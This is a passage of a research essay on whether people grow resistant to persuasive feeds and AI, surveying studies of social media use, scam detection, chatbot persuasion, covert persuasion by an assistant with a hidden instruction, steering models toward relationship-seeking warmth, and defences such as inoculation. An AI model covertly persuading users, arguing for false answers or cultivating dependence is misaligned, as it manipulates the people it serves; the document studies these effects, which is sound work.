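The newest phone data fit that trend. Apptopia found that Americans aged 17 to 25 spent 39% more time on social apps in 2026 than the average user, while those aged 46 and over spent 24% less. From March to July, time on the five largest apps fell sharply among people over 35 and rose among the young. Social apps' share of all phone use still fell, from 43.6% in April to 41.4% in July, because people were spending even more time on other things.

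Young people use feeds the most in nearly every survey, and they also tend to spend the most time online. MediaWorks (2025), summarising Ofcom's report, puts daily time online at 6 hours 20 minutes for people aged 18 to 24 and 3 hours 20 minutes for those over 65. This gap may be due to age rather than generation.

### The same age, year after year

Portugal has one of the few surveys that ask people of the same age the same questions each year. The state invites everyone who turns 18 to a National Defence Day, and the addiction agency, ICAD, has surveyed those who attend every year since 2015 except 2020. The Portugal News (2025) reports that 91,989 took part in 2024. The table combines the 2024 results with those in *Comportamentos Aditivos aos 18 anos* (Carapinha, Calado and Neto, 2026) and with earlier figures from RTP Madeira and ICAD's *Problemas associados à utilização da Internet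 entre os jovens de 18 anos*.

| Share of 18-year-olds who | 2017 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were online for five or more hours a day | 29% | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| Had at least one problem linked to internet use in the past year | 23% | 36% | 36% | 35% |
| Started using the internet before the age of 10 | 31% | 41% | 39% | 39% |

The problems include emotional distress, poor results at school or work, and trouble with money. Compared with 18-year-olds in 2017, those in 2023 were more likely to have been online since early childhood. They also spent more time online and reported more problems. This counts against the idea that starting early makes people better at managing their use.

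The later-born group may have been just as resistant, though, but faced a stronger pull, because TikTok spread, recommendations improved and a pandemic kept teenagers indoors between 2017 and 2023. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because the share reporting problems had already risen from 22.9% to 26.8% by 2019.

Heavy use has fallen by three points since 2023, which is more than chance would produce in a survey of this size. The fall may be a first sign of adaptation or a return towards the trend before the pandemic. The questions cover all internet use, including study and films, but heavy use of social media specifically, six hours a day or more, fell too, by two points over the same two years.

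The Portuguese market research firm Marktest found a much larger change. *Young people in Portugal cut back on social media use* (Xun, 2025) reports its finding that the share of young people using social media fell by 22% in two years. Yet in both 2023 and 2025, 97% of the 18-year-olds ICAD surveyed were using it. Marktest may have covered a wider range of ages or a narrower kind of use, but ICAD's official survey asked far more people and has kept its questions nearly unchanged.

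In the Spanish region of Aragon, the rate of problematic internet use among students aged 14 to 18 has stayed at 19.5% for two years, according to Aragón Digital's *One in five teenagers in Aragon makes compulsive use of the internet* (2026). American teenagers' daily hours of screen entertainment, which include television and games, rose from 7 hours 22 minutes in 2019 to 8 hours 39 minutes in 2021, according to Common Sense Media's *Two Years Into the Pandemic, Media Use Has Increased 17%*. They may have dipped since. Common Sense Media (2026) reports about eight hours for a typical teenager, but it has changed the age ranges it surveys, so the results are not strictly comparable.

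### Regret and cutting back

Young people may be changing how they think about feeds before they change how long they spend on them. In *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 44% of teenagers said they had cut back on social media, up from 39% a year earlier. But the question did not ask how much they had cut back, and people can cut back for a week and then return.

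Most teenagers are content with how much time they spend on feeds. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) is a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Among TikTok users, 63% said they spent about the right amount of time there, 28% too much and 9% too little. On Instagram and Snapchat, 19% of each platform's users said too much. Parents were more concerned, and 44% of those whose teenagers used TikTok thought their child spent too much time on it.

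Sceptics about capture can fairly cite that 63%, but 37% of the TikTok users said the app hurt their sleep, so at least one in eleven reported this without saying they spent too long there. A teenager who compares her use with her friends' may regard an hour of lost sleep as normal.

Common Sense Media found something similar among Americans aged 9 to 17. More of them watched short videos daily than did any other activity in the survey, but for most kinds of media, far more young people used them than said they enjoyed them "a lot". Some of that gap is to be expected, since people often use things they don't enjoy a lot. Ofcom interviewed British children who used "brain rot" to mean both chaotic short videos and the feeling they leave behind. On four of the main services, 15–24% of the time that children aged 8 to 14 spent fell between 9pm and 5am. The children Ofcom interviewed can name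 the effect, but it is not clear that this helps them stop.

Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 67% of British adults sometimes spend too long on their devices and 40% do so on most days. The share of social media users who actively post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49%. Ofcom warns that it changed its survey methods, so these trends are only indicative. The New Daily's *Feel like social media is less friendly?* describes a survey of 1,000 American users by Incogni, a technology company, in which 55% of users overall and 60% of Gen Z said they posted less than they did five years ago.

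People seem to be learning that posts can come back to embarrass them. Ofcom found that 49% of adults worried about this, up from 43% the year before. But someone who has stopped posting can watch just as many videos, and optimised feeds compete for viewing.

Young people can also appear to resist feeds when they have only chosen different apps from their parents. According to Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), only 31% of American teenagers use Facebook, but majorities use YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat.

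Ofcom has also interviewed about 20 adults repeatedly since 2005, more than half of whom have taken part for at least 15 years. Some now set time limits, delete apps or leave their phones at home when they go out, so years of experience have not made such limits unnecessary for them. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

### Who spots a trick?

Ofcom tests people's skill directly by showing them mock-ups of misleading material. The results below come from Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) and a summary of it, YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise*.

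| Test | All who took it | Age groups that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify sponsored links among search results | 51% | 59% of over-65s, 37% of people aged 16 to 24 |
| Respond safely to a scam email | 83% | 92% of over-65s, 70% of people aged 25 to 34 |
| Identify a fake social media profile | 76% | 86% of people aged 16 to 24 |

Younger people do better with profiles, which they see every day, and older people do better with email and search results. This fits the idea that people learn to handle particular settings more than they develop a general wariness. In Ofcom's 2026 results, people aged 16 to 24 were again the best at spotting the fake profile, with 88% succeeding. People aged 25 to 34 (17%) and 35 to 44 (15%) were the most likely to misjudge it, although both groups are very active online. Many 25-to-34-year-olds have used social media since school, so they would be among the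 best if years of use were enough.

The scam test may overstate older people's skill at spotting scams, because Ofcom counted deleting or ignoring the email as a safe response. Someone who ignores every unexpected email would pass. If one person ignores 92% of scams and 60% of genuine messages, and another ignores 70% of scams and 10% of genuine messages, the first will lose less money to fraudsters but the second is much better at telling the two apart. A fairer test of skill would include genuine emails.

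*The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) asks people to judge whether each of 20 news headlines is real or fake; half are real. When the polling company YouGov gave it to about 1,500 American adults in 2023, 36% of those over 65 got a high score (more than 16 right), compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 29. People who spent nine or more hours a day online for fun were half as likely to score highly as those who spent two hours or less (15% against 30%). This is a correlation, and the heaviest users may differ in education or interest in the news. Still, it is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure trained people to spot falsehoods.

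Older people do not always act on this skill. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) linked a survey to Facebook records from the 2016 American election campaign. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest group, although more than nine in ten users shared none. People taking a test know they are being checked on whether they can spot a fake, but on Facebook they may share an article because it supports their side, without asking whether it is true.

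Both results might reflect age, since people learn more about politics and the news as they get older. They might also reflect birth year, because today's over-65s grew up with newspapers and first used Facebook late in life. One round of testing cannot separate these explanations.

Repeated tests show no improvement in the population as a whole. The share of British adults who responded safely to the scam email was 88% in 2022, 86% in 2023, 83% in the 2025 report and 82% in the 2026 report, although the change of methods affects the last comparison. YouthLink Scotland reports that adults' ability to recognise online advertising has not improved in the long term. Google's users became less likely to click on poor ads, so they may have learned to skip ads without getting better at recognising them.

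Lusa (2026), a Portuguese news agency, reports that children in the EU Kids Online study were also more confident in their digital skills than their understanding of algorithms and platforms' business models justified. This could matter because, in the Dutch research on advertising, only a deeper understanding of commercials seemed to protect older children.

### Italians who grew up with entertainment television

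Feeds are too new for anyone to have followed people who grew up with them into middle age, but economists have done something similar for television. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) studied Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the early 1980s, years before he first ran for office in 1994. In its early years, the network showed mostly light entertainment and no news. Some towns could receive it before 1985 and others only later, partly because hills blocked the signal.

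Durante and colleagues compared towns with early access to similar towns without it. In 1994, Berlusconi's party did about one percentage point better in the early towns, and the advantage lasted through five elections, or almost two decades. The effect came mainly from the groups that watched the most television, the very young and the elderly. People exposed as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less engaged in civic life. The researchers argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist appeals.

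This design is much stronger than a survey for studying generational differences, because it compares people of the same age in the same year who differed in which programmes reached their homes. Early and heavy exposure made those Italians, if anything, easier to persuade years after the programmes had aired.

The study measured votes, however, not how well television held people's attention. Berlusconi also owned the channels, so viewers' loyalty to them may have helped him in ways that would not apply to other politicians. The harm to children's skills probably depended on what television replaced, since an hour of it may help a child who would otherwise have little to do but harm one who would otherwise read. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used the staggered arrival of television in American cities in the 1940s and 1950s in much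 the same way. They found that each extra year of television before school raised test scores in adolescence by about 0.02 SD, and they could rule out any sizeable harm.

By that reasoning, the effect of growing up with feeds depends on what children would otherwise have done. Common Sense Media found that screens leave American children little time for other activities, but it did not follow the children over time to see what they missed.

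### Can people still concentrate?

If feeds had damaged people's ability to concentrate, scores on attention tests should have fallen since smartphones arrived. One widely used test, the d2, takes under five minutes. It consists of rows of the letters d and p with small dashes around them, and people have 20 seconds per row to cross out every d that has two dashes.

Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2024), in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, combined results from 287 samples in 32 countries, covering more than 21,000 people tested between 1990 and 2021. Adults' concentration scores rose moderately over that period. Children's scores did not rise, but children in later samples worked through the test faster and made more errors than those in earlier samples.

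This is a fairer comparison between generations than most of the evidence offers, because the test changed little while new groups of people kept taking it. The adults' results are hard to reconcile with the claim that modern media have ruined people's ability to pay attention. The children's results could mean that today's children are more impulsive, perhaps because of fast-moving media. But schools, teaching methods and familiarity with timed tests also changed, and the trend began before anyone had a smartphone.

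The d2 measures how well people concentrate when a tester asks them to. A student could score well and still find it impossible to leave TikTok alone while revising. Castelo and colleagues found that two weeks without mobile internet improved adults' performance on a different, duller test of sustained attention. So phones may be reducing the attention people bring to a task, even if people's ability to concentrate for five minutes has grown over the decades.

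### What repeated testing at one age would settle

Only the Portuguese surveys, the American figures for teenagers' screen time and the attention tests compare people of the same age at different dates, and so bear directly on whether one generation does better than the last. Even these comparisons don't separate the effects of birth year from those of calendar year. Ofcom's tests and the headline test compared age groups at one time, and the differences they found may disappear as the young grow older.

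Suppose, with invented numbers, that 88% of 20-year-olds and 75% of 30-year-olds can spot a fake profile in 2026. By 2036 the first group will be 30. If their score has fallen to 75%, the gap was due to age, perhaps because 20-year-olds spend more time looking at strangers' profiles. If it is still 88%, they have probably kept an advantage that people ten years older never had. A simultaneous rise at every age would suggest a change that affected everyone, such as better warnings from the apps.

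Portugal could extend this to the feed itself at little cost, since young people at its Defence Day already answer the survey on tablets. Each year the agency could give a random half of them a feed saved in 2026 and the other half a current one, for up to ten minutes, and tell them they could stop at any time. If each year's 18-year-olds stopped sooner than the previous year's on both feeds, that would be the best evidence yet that younger generations are becoming harder to keep on a feed. If they stopped sooner only on the saved feed, the reason might be that its videos were out of date.

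Following the children who joined TikTok earliest would also help, but it will take years. Someone who was eight in 2020 will turn 18 in 2030, and the Italian study found effects still visible in elections more than twenty years after the first broadcasts.

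## How people respond to repeated contact with persuasive AI

Persuasive AI is an AI system, usually a conversational one, that changes people's beliefs, choices or attachments, by design or as a side effect. A feed picks from existing posts, so a viewer who has learned to recognise a type of post can scroll past it. A chatbot writes each reply for its reader and can answer an objection as soon as the reader raises it. If people learn to resist persuasive AI, it should move them less after many conversations than in the first. Most experiments cover only one conversation, but they show how much a single conversation can influence people.

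### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points.

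| Change to the model | Gain in persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 27%, to 10.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

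A company can quickly make its model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version of about the same size from August 2024. People would have had to become 27% less responsive in those seven months to cancel out the improvement.

Voters are harder to persuade when they are choosing a president. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. These shifts are larger than the average effect of political advertising, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment.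 Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

On average, early studies found AI no better than people at persuasion. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a practically zero difference of 0.02 SD. But results varied widely between studies, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which Hackenburg's team found much less persuasive than a conversation.

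Newer models have overtaken humans at persuasion in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It lost this advantage only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed.

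The effects of a single conversation fade, as three of these experiments found when researchers contacted people again.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
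| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% (0.4 of 7.3 points), which could be chance |

Fading complicates any search for resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone talks to a persuasive AI once a month, that each conversation moves them 9 points, and that a third of any shift survives until the next month. Their opinion stands 9 points from where it started after the first conversation, 12 after the second and 13 after the third, and it never passes 13.5:

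9 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 9 / (1 − 1/3) = 13.5

A researcher might conclude that someone had learned to resist persuasive AI even though every conversation changed their views as much as the first. To detect resistance, researchers have to measure the effect of each new conversation separately.

### Ten questions with the same partner

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied repeated persuasion over a ten-question quiz. Of the 888 participants, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model made by Anthropic. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Participants earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when participants chose the answer they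 had argued for. Those with a partner knew that it might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

The researchers measured compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader had argued for.

| Persuader | All questions | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 59.9% | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 88.6% | 45.7% |

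Quiz takers who ignored the persuader would still choose the answer it argued for about half the time, so a rate of 50% means no influence. Claude raised that rate by about 17 points and human persuaders by about 10. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got 55% of those questions right, compared with 70% for people working alone.

Claude's influence shrank as the quiz went on, while the humans' stayed the same. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than with humans and fell by about 1 point with each further question, which works out at roughly 72% on the first question and 63% on the tenth. By then Claude had lost about two-fifths of its influence but was still slightly ahead of the humans. In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, compliance fell by 0.8 points per question.

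Liu and colleagues looked for causes after seeing the results, so their explanations are tentative. One is that people tired of the AI's style. The researchers used a later Claude model to count repeated rhetorical habits and got 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans. Research on persuasion knowledge suggests that people resist a tactic once they notice it. But style doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people did not tire of Claude's correct arguments.

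Compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but by only 0.45 points, which could be chance, when it argued for the right one. Among quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude on all questions afterwards fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Claude used more words of total certainty than the human persuaders did, and earlier research suggests that confident speakers lose more credibility when others find out they are wrong.

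Well-informed quiz takers are more likely to catch an error and may be harder to persuade anyway. But the same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after), which suggests that knowledge alone does not explain the drop. People may also have had less trust in the human partners to lose, since they followed them less from the start.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people can learn to resist an AI. Participants seem to have learned that this partner was unreliable, much as Google's users clicked less after seeing poor ads. It probably helped that Claude was wrong half the time, on questions many people could answer themselves. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule or a rash has fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

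### Weeks with an assistant that is usually right

When an AI is mostly helpful, people may come to agree with it more. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a month-long study of people who repeatedly discussed possible misinformation with an AI. The share of their contributions that agreed with the AI rose from a little over a fifth in the first week to 28.5% in the last. They questioned the AI slightly more often by the end, but their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. Agreeing more may have been sensible if the AI was usually right, but they did not get better at judging for themselves when it was wrong.

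*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of a single online shopping session, suggests that further sessions with an AI that is selling something might either build trust and strengthen the effect or make shoppers suspicious.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help to show whether persuasive AI changes people's opinions less with repeated contact. Every week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model and rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The paper does not analyse whether these ratings fell. Any such analysis will have to allow for dropout, because 2,644 people registered and the dataset includes only those who completed all four conversations and passed quality checks.

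The longest experiment on political persuasion ended in autumn 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those four weeks.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them, chosen at random, used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) whenever there was a natural opening. The others used the ordinary assistant, and at the end 632 of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

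Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 voter in 100, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted about 21 in 100.

Resistance can explain little of this difference. Forty per cent of people in the hidden-instruction group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings for it. When the argument came up, it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received it at least once, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD.

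Repetition did not seem to make the argument more persuasive. The effect did not grow across weekly surveys. People whose usual topics offered the most openings for the argument encountered it 2.4 times as often as those whose topics offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. On average, though, people encountered it only two or three times in eight weeks, so the trial hardly tested frequent repetition.

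Users were slightly more likely than the comparison group to call the assistant biased or say it was trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to go on using it after the study. But they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the suspicion lasted or led anyone to leave.

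The people who had the open conversation had already used the same assistant for twelve weeks, but a single conversation still moved them a long way.

### Enjoying it less and missing it more

An AI can also influence people by becoming a companion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others politics.

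The researchers wanted to make the AI more or less friendly by precise amounts. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that separates warm, relationship-seeking replies from cold, formal ones. They then added a chosen amount of the pattern while the model wrote its replies:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model's replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and signs of personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 they were formal and distant, and at λ = 0 they were the same as usual. Each participant talked to one of five versions.

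In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points as people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so, which looks like habituation to friendliness. Their ratings of how helpful the AI was hardly changed.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. The researchers measured it weekly as separation distress, or how sad people felt when conversations ended. This rose by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

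Distress rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. It also rose with the cold versions, so some of the rise may reflect the end of a daily routine. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups.

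People can enjoy something less and still find it harder to give up. Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting it, and one can change without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening with an AI companion is worth 70 points to someone in the first week and an evening without it is worth 60. A month later, an evening with it is worth 64, but an evening without it is worth only 45 because she has got used to the company. Someone who measured only her enjoyment of the companion would conclude that she was losing interest, even though the gap between evenings with and without it has grown from 10 points to 19.

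Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of developing dependence. That figure is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would fall into this group if the two trends went up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was about one more for every 11 people.

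Moderately warm versions, at about λ = 0.5, were the most appealing and produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, and found that models had been getting warmer since 2023. If they are right, a company that responds to users' preferences could move towards the level of warmth that produces the strongest attachment.

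A month with the warm versions did not improve people's mental health or social lives. However, everyone in the trial received a daily prompt to talk to the AI, so the trial did not measure how much they would have used it by choice.

Two other trials suggest that attachment depends partly on the user and partly on the routine. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. People who trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it at the start tended to become more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

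### Does repeated manipulation wear people down?

Repeated contact might even weaken people's defences. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) studied 120 people recruited through academic mailing lists and online communities. Each person did twelve tasks with AI-written advice, some of it neutral and some appealing to expert authority, urgency, majority opinion or the common good. The researchers measured reactions immediately, a day later and a week later. Three or more manipulative interactions were associated with a 28% lower recovery rate, meaning a slower return to earlier behaviour.

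This result is much less solid than it sounds. The recovery rate comes from a mathematical model, adapted from epidemic models, in which people move between being susceptible, influenced and recovered. The statistics imply that all 120 people saw all four kinds of manipulation, so nobody had fewer than four manipulative interactions, and it is unclear what the 28% is measured against. The model also gives a recovery rate for neutral replies, although these contained no manipulation to recover from. The study also partly simulated social contact, by having people read excerpts from earlier participants' answers instead of talking to one another.

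### From weeks to years

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest follow-up, covers about a year but is not an experiment. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, partly because people who relied on it had less contact with others. But lonely people may be more likely to keep using such an app, and nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey.

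Researchers cannot assume that the shorter trends would continue. Learning often levels off, as it did among Google's users, so compliance with Claude might not have kept falling by a point per question until it reached the no-influence level of 50%, at about the twenty-third question. Separation distress cannot keep rising at 1.92 points a week, because within a year it would have risen by the full 100 points of the scale.

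Trials of a few weeks are also too short to show what happens when a person comes to rely on an AI instead of friends, or when the company replaces the model. People who grow wary of one model's style may not be wary of the next model's, just as laboratory participants had to relearn what to ignore when the background changed.

A year-long trial could give everyone the same assistant. A random half would have an openly persuasive conversation on a new topic every week, while the other half had ordinary conversations. In the last week, some people in each half would discuss a topic new to everyone with the same persuasive AI, and the rest would have a neutral conversation for comparison. If the AI changed the opinions of the experienced half less, they would have become more resistant. To test whether improvements in the AI outpaced this resistance, researchers could keep the original model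 for some of the experienced half and upgrade it for the rest.

| What to measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Opinion change after talking to an AI with an unfamiliar style | Whether resistance carries over to new systems |
| Compliance with true and false arguments separately | Whether people are more discerning or just distrust everything |
| Use during weeks without payment or reminders, counting people who quit as zero | Whether the AI still holds people who are free to leave |
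| Enjoyment, and the payment people would accept to give the AI up | Whether liking and wanting have separated |
| Opinions again after six months | Whether lasting effects shrink as well as immediate ones |

Based on the trial by Velez and colleagues, roughly 2,800 people would have to finish an experiment for it to detect that experience had cut the AI's influence by 30%. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of the open conversation at 0.36 SD, using data from 1,406 people, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.027. Comparing two such estimates, one for experienced people and one for newcomers, gives a standard error of 0.027 × √2, or about 0.038. An experiment can usually detect a difference 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 0.11 SD, or 30% of the original effect.

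If only 37% stayed for the year, as in the Character.AI surveys, the researchers would need to recruit about 7,600 people. They would also have to survey those who left, since some may have stopped talking to the AI because they had noticed its influence.

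## Which defences depend on people adapting

A trial of that kind would take more than a year, and AI companies would release several new models before it ended. Anyone who wants to protect users now has to choose defences without knowing how much resistance people will develop on their own, and some defences rely on that resistance more than others.

| Defence | What users have to do | Who has to keep up when the AI improves |
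|---|---|---|
| Lessons and drills | Remember a lesson and apply it at the right moment | Users |
| Labels and warnings | Read them and take them seriously | Users and whoever writes the warnings |
| Software that monitors a conversation | Leave it on and act on its alerts | The software's makers |
| Limits on what companies may build | Nothing | Companies and regulators |

### Lessons that fade

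Psychological inoculation involves warning people that someone may try to mislead them, then showing them a weakened example of the trick and explaining what is wrong with it. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how long the protection lasts.

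The three lessons were a text about climate change, a game called *Bad News* in which players spread their own fake news, and a short video about misleading emotional language. Some people got a booster eight or nine days later. People who saw a misleading petition without reading the climate text lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate from 84% to 80%, while those who read the text before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%.

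| Lesson | Effect straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 SD | 0.38 SD | 0.28 SD | 0.48 SD |
| Game | 0.78 SD | 0.24 SD, which could be chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 SD | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 SD | 0.25 to 0.44 SD, depending on the booster |

The text lost more than 60% of its effect in a month. The video's effect lasted better here, but Maertens and colleagues report that across all their video experiments, it stopped being statistically significant within two weeks unless people had a booster. The best predictor of lasting protection was how much people remembered. A booster video that reviewed how emotional language works had a larger effect (0.44 SD) than one that only reminded people of the threat (0.26 SD).

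Regular reminders might therefore help people remember such a lesson, but the lesson also has to address the technique being used. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information, and a video about emotional language does little to protect people from a one-sided selection of facts. Teachers could write a new lesson on selective evidence, but they would need to reach everyone again, with reminders, each time AI models started using a more persuasive method.

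### A drill for 19,500 hospital staff

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, covers eight months of these drills among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. A randomly chosen comparison group saw only an error message when they clicked.

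Trained employees failed the phishing drills 1.7 percentage points less often on average, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The choice of email made a much bigger difference, as 1–2% of employees fell for the weakest and about 30% for the strongest. A criminal who writes a better email can therefore gain many times the clicks that training prevents. If training cuts clicks on the strongest email by the same 9.5%, about 27% of trained staff will still fall for it (30 × 0.905).

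The gain was small partly because people ignored the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who left early. They may have been more careful to begin with, though people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such improvement. The drills also taught only those who clicked, about one employee in ten in a typical drill.

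An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. In the group that received training, 801 people fell for two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. Both trials tested people in their real inboxes during ordinary work, so they are a better guide to workplace training than laboratory studies in which volunteers spend 15 minutes on a lesson. Mandatory lessons for everyone might do more, but staff at UC San Diego Health who had recently taken their compulsory annual security course were no harder to fool.

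### Can people still tell when an AI wrote something?

Some people learn to recognise AI-written text without any lessons. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of articles. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did no better than guessing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles, but also mislabelled about half of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used chatbots for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and rarely mislabelled a human one. The majority verdict of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

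Nobody told the five people which answers were right, so they seem to have learned from everyday use. But Russell and colleagues found one person with this ability and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so the study does not show how many frequent users have it.

The skill may also fail on new models. During the study OpenAI released o1-pro, which none of the five had seen before. Four still did well. The fifth had caught 87–100% of the articles by earlier models, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers told the model to write more like a human. This reader had relied too heavily on informal language as a sign of human writing.

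All the models in that study date from 2024, so it does not show whether such readers can still spot AI writing. Other studies mostly test different kinds of reader, and their results are worse:

- In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not distinguish news articles by AI from those by humans, even when the AI was a small, freely available model.
- University lecturers in a study covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.
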